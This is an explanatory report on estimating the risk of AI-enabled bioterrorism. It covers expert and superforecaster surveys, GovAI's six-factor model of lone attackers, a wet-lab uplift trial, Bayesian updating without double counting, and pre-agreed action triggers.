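Because attacks are so rare, any estimate of the current risk has to combine the other indicators with judgements about who would attempt an attack and how far they would get. In 2025, one group of researchers did this by surveying experts and forecasters, and another researcher did it by multiplying together estimates for each step of one kind of attack.

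### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under 13 hypothetical advances in AI and several safeguards.

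| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about 90% of the increase in the last scenario, but they require developers to keep leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and major economies to make DNA companies screen customers and orders. Neither condition held in December 2026, so the 0.4% estimate does not apply at present.

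Most participants expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 with five teams of virologists and found that the model had matched the best of them by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

The 1.5% figure records what experts believed about a hypothetical situation. Nobody has observed how often epidemics occur with and without such a model, so the figure doesn't establish that the annual risk has been 1.5% ever since. An expert who expected the milestone after 2030, but had to assume it would arrive by early 2026, would probably also imagine that AI had advanced unexpectedly fast in many other ways. The 1.5% includes the risk from that progress. If the test was just easier for AI than the expert had thought, the right revision is smaller.

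A rule of probability shows how unlikely the experts' own numbers made the milestone. If *C* is the milestone and *E* the epidemic, then:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* | *C*) *P*(*C*) + *P*(*E* | not *C*) (1 − *P*(*C*))

With *P*(*E*) at 0.3% and *P*(*E* | *C*) at 1.5%, *P*(*C*) cannot exceed 20%, even if the risk without the milestone were zero. (Medians from a group need not obey the rule exactly, but a single consistent forecaster's numbers must.)

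In the table, the median forecast for enabling half of non-experts to make a virus was slightly lower than for a high score on a written test, even though the first is much closer to an attack. The gap may be noise in a small sample, but either way, the figures are too rough to rank the two capabilities by danger.

### What forecasters did when a result arrived

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a follow-up survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how novices would perform in the Cambridge wet-lab trial before seeing the results. They also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one started by a laboratory accident, that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

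Their median forecast was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology milestone months earlier. A conditional forecast from one panel can therefore be a poor guide to what the next panel will believe once the condition is met. The participants and the definition of the event were different, so the results do not show that anyone changed their mind.

Most forecasters overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the trial's core tasks. The median forecast was 27%, with a median of 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, but only 5.2% of the novices succeeded. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

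The two surveys found errors in opposite directions. AI did well on a virology test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped novices with laboratory work less than they expected. Correcting only the first error, by moving every forecast that depends on a benchmark to an earlier date, could make the forecasts less accurate.

### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the other approach. Righetti, a researcher at the policy research organisation GovAI, models attacks by one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, who make a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model leaves out states, larger groups, chemical weapons and bacteria such as anthrax. It has six factors:

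expected deaths a year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

The table gives Righetti's central estimates without further advances in AI. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Factor | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with the relevant education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
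| *O*: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: share of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| *E*: chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *D*: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

For the biologists, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 capable people. Multiplying by 0.3 per million gives 0.006 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.0016 for STEM graduates and 0.0005 for the others, or about 0.008 in total. A fifth of these attacks would cause an epidemic, so the annual probability is about 0.16%. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor from a range, and reported 0.15%. PhD biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the baseline risk.

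The evidence behind the factors varies in quality. Census and education data support *A*, and records of natural epidemics support *D*. Success in the laboratory, *L*, depends partly on persistence. Righetti assumes that each doubling of the time required halves the number of people still trying, and the surveyed forecasters thought most successful STEM graduates would need at least a year. AI would therefore raise *L* substantially only if it helped novices succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up.

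The estimate for willingness to try, *R*, is the weakest. Righetti judged from past cases that about two people in 30 years might have sought an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with known plots against US presidents suggested a rate ten times higher. His figure for STEM graduates, 0.03, lies between the two, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Reports of plots and chatbot misuse can inform this estimate, but Righetti suggests that governments' private information may narrow the range more.

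### Where test results enter the model

Righetti defines two results that would change the estimates. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. In the second, AI lets STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

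Righetti estimates that if both happened, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The first result directly changes only one number in the model, the graduates' laboratory success rate. The other changes are his judgements about what would follow. Multiplying his central estimates shows how much each change contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability |
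|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhD biologists' success doubles and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

The trial result alone accounts for roughly a threefold increase, and assumptions that the trial would not test raise it to sevenfold. Those assumptions are plausible, since a model that helps graduates would probably help others, and weapons that are easier to make may attract more people. The planning result has no net effect in the calculation because Righetti assumes that better plans would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the newly capable people.

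The Cambridge trial did not come close to the first threshold. An approximate 95% interval for AI's effect on the core tasks runs from a decrease of 10 percentage points to an increase of 7, which excludes a 10-point gain. But the participants had less time than Righetti's definition allows, their tasks were simpler, and they used models from mid-2025.

The risk model does not include a VCT score, so using one requires someone to estimate what it implies for *L*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a procedure, which its developers use for cyberattacks. Experts consider a series of benchmark tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and estimate the corresponding factor in the risk model. Their answers form a curve that gives an estimate for a new score without a new survey, though the curve is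 still expert opinion.

### How far the estimates differ

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own figures. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Righetti | Six experts | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual probability, both results | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
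| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, both results | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The group medians are close, but individuals disagreed so strongly that some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The superforecasters thought people were somewhat more willing to try than Righetti did, and their upper figure for STEM graduates was about three times his. The subject experts expected AI to create fewer capable people, 350,000 in total compared with his 981,000. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* confusingly gives the author's own conclusion as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

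Righetti's baseline range spans a factor of 70, ten times the size of the effect he attributes to AI. But much of that uncertainty is about how many people want to cause an epidemic, and an error there raises or lowers both the baseline and the AI scenario. The ratio between them could therefore be roughly right even if both levels are wrong.

The ratio also helps assess bolder claims. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that publicly available models with virology skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because so few people previously had those skills. In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newly capable are less likely to try than PhD biologists. For the risk to rise a hundredfold or more, far more people would have to become capable, or the newly capable would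 have to be much more willing to try.

### Combining signals without counting them twice

New evidence changes a probability through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The calculation uses odds instead of probabilities:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst assigns a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that AI has made biological weapons much easier to obtain. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, independent signal with a ratio of 2 doubles them to 6 to 9, or 40%.

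Two signals are independent here if seeing one does not make the other more likely, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Signals often aren't independent because they share a cause. For example, a new AI model may set a record on a virology test and also prompt a wave of forum posts about chatbots and weapons. The invented figures below show the effect of a shared cause.

| Signal | Chance if weapons are easier to obtain | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio |
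|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in test scores | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Rise in online talk, considered alone | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Rise in online talk, given a jump in scores | 80% | 75% | 1.07 |

Once scores have jumped, more talk is likely whether or not weapons have become easier to obtain, because people are discussing the new model, so the talk multiplies the odds by only 1.07. Together, the signals multiply the odds by 3.2, which gives a probability of 26%. An analyst who treated the signals as independent would get 40%.

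The same error is easy to make with the published forecasts. The median expert raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% for the VCT milestone, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a ratio of about 2.3. Applying both ratios to the 0.3% baseline would give a risk of 3.4%. But good troubleshooting advice is one reason novices might succeed in such a trial, so this would count some of the same evidence twice.

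Forecasts also depend on other indicators, because experts read the same test results as everyone else. An analyst who counts both a high VCT score and the alarm it caused among experts counts the score twice. The two 2025 studies overlap too, because Righetti used the survey's answers for several factors and the institute recommended his five superforecasters from among its participants.

### The case against putting a number on it

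Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of AI-enabled epidemics, because there have been none. Years without one provide little information. If the true annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97%, and if it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. It would take about 190 years without one to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Peppin and colleagues had already described much of the research on AI and biological risk as speculative, and a probability derived from that research is no better founded.

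Earlier forecasts were also based on vague questions. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. START's database records a cluster of attacks by al-Qa'ida in Iraq in 2007, so whether the experts were right depends on what counts as an attack. The newer surveys avoid this ambiguity by specifying a number of deaths.

Forecasters can at least build a track record on intermediate questions, such as the result of a trial. The 15 people who best predicted the Cambridge results and related questions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. This only weakly supports the lower figure, because people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting terrorism. It also doesn't settle whether to trust superforecasters or specialists when they disagree. Williams reports in *What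 do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally expected less catastrophic biological risk than specialists did.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Righetti's reviewers read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He acknowledges that people who see the evidence can give better-informed answers but are less independent. In the follow-up survey, forecasts converged after participants saw both the trial results and one another's numbers, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from learning rather than anchoring. Some participants may also have already known the 0.3% figure published in 2025.

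A single figure can also hide wide disagreement within the group. In the first round of the follow-up survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The figure depends on the choice of average too. If five people answered 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean about 1.3%. The median is less sensitive to one careless answer, but it would still be 0.3% if the most worried person had said 50%.

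Precise probabilities are hardest to justify for AI capabilities that nobody has seen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that experts' estimates had longer tails when the assumed AI was more capable. Estimates from language models simulating experts did not show this pattern, so replacing a human panel with them could make the forecast look more certain than it should.

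### Why decisions need a number anyway

A company that releases a model, or a government that declines to regulate one, acts as if the risk is below some level. That assumption goes unexamined unless someone states a probability.

Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from US government practice. At that value, a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of the extra deaths in his scenario would be worth its cost if AI would otherwise add more than about 230 expected deaths a year. His central estimate is 12,000, so the safeguard would still be worthwhile if he had overestimated the increase fiftyfold.

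A very rough estimate is enough here because the break-even point is far from the central figure. If the safeguard cost $50 billion, the break-even point would be about 11,400 deaths, which is too close to the central figure for the same estimate to show whether the safeguard is worth its cost. The objection about false precision is strongest in close cases like this. It is a reason to publish ranges and break-even points, but not to leave out the probability.

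### Agreeing in advance what a result will mean

People can explain away almost any result after they have seen it. To prevent this, forecasters can state beforehand how much each possible result would change their estimate, and decision-makers can commit to a response. Parry and colleagues come closest to the first step, since their participants gave forecasts for several possible results of a repeat of the Cambridge trial with newer models. The actions in the last column are illustrative.

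| Novices who complete the core tasks with AI | Median outbreak forecast for 2028 | Possible action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | Keep current safeguards and test the next generation of models |
| 25% | 0.7% | Commission an independent review and restrict detailed laboratory help until it reports |
| 50% | 1.3% | Limit such help to verified researchers and extend DNA screening to all customers |

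A trial the size of the Cambridge trial could tell these results apart. If 19 of 77 people with AI succeeded, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 35%, which excludes both 5% and 50%. The Cambridge trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but the trigger for strong action can be set at a large benefit. Participants expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so a result of 25% would be a surprise.

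The commitment should specify:

- the test, the models and the treatment of refusals;
- the result that counts, including how to handle statistical uncertainty;
- the size of the forecast revision;
- the action, who must take it and by when;
- which other signals the revision already includes;
- a date for replacing the trigger.

The fifth item prevents double counting. If online talk rises after a new model passes the trigger, the rise should change the forecast only if it is larger than publicity about the model would explain.

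Different actions also need different trigger levels. A weak signal can justify an easy, reversible step, such as repeating a test or reviewing a sample of flagged accounts, because a false alarm does little harm. Withdrawing a model from legitimate researchers requires stronger evidence. For DNA orders, the trigger should be a rise in the referral rate while the hazard list stays the same.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) milestone shows why a trigger needs an expiry date. OpenAI's o3 reached it years earlier than most experts had expected, and nobody had agreed what should happen next. A useful replacement would be a result that current models have not reached, with a forecast and a response set before anyone runs the test.
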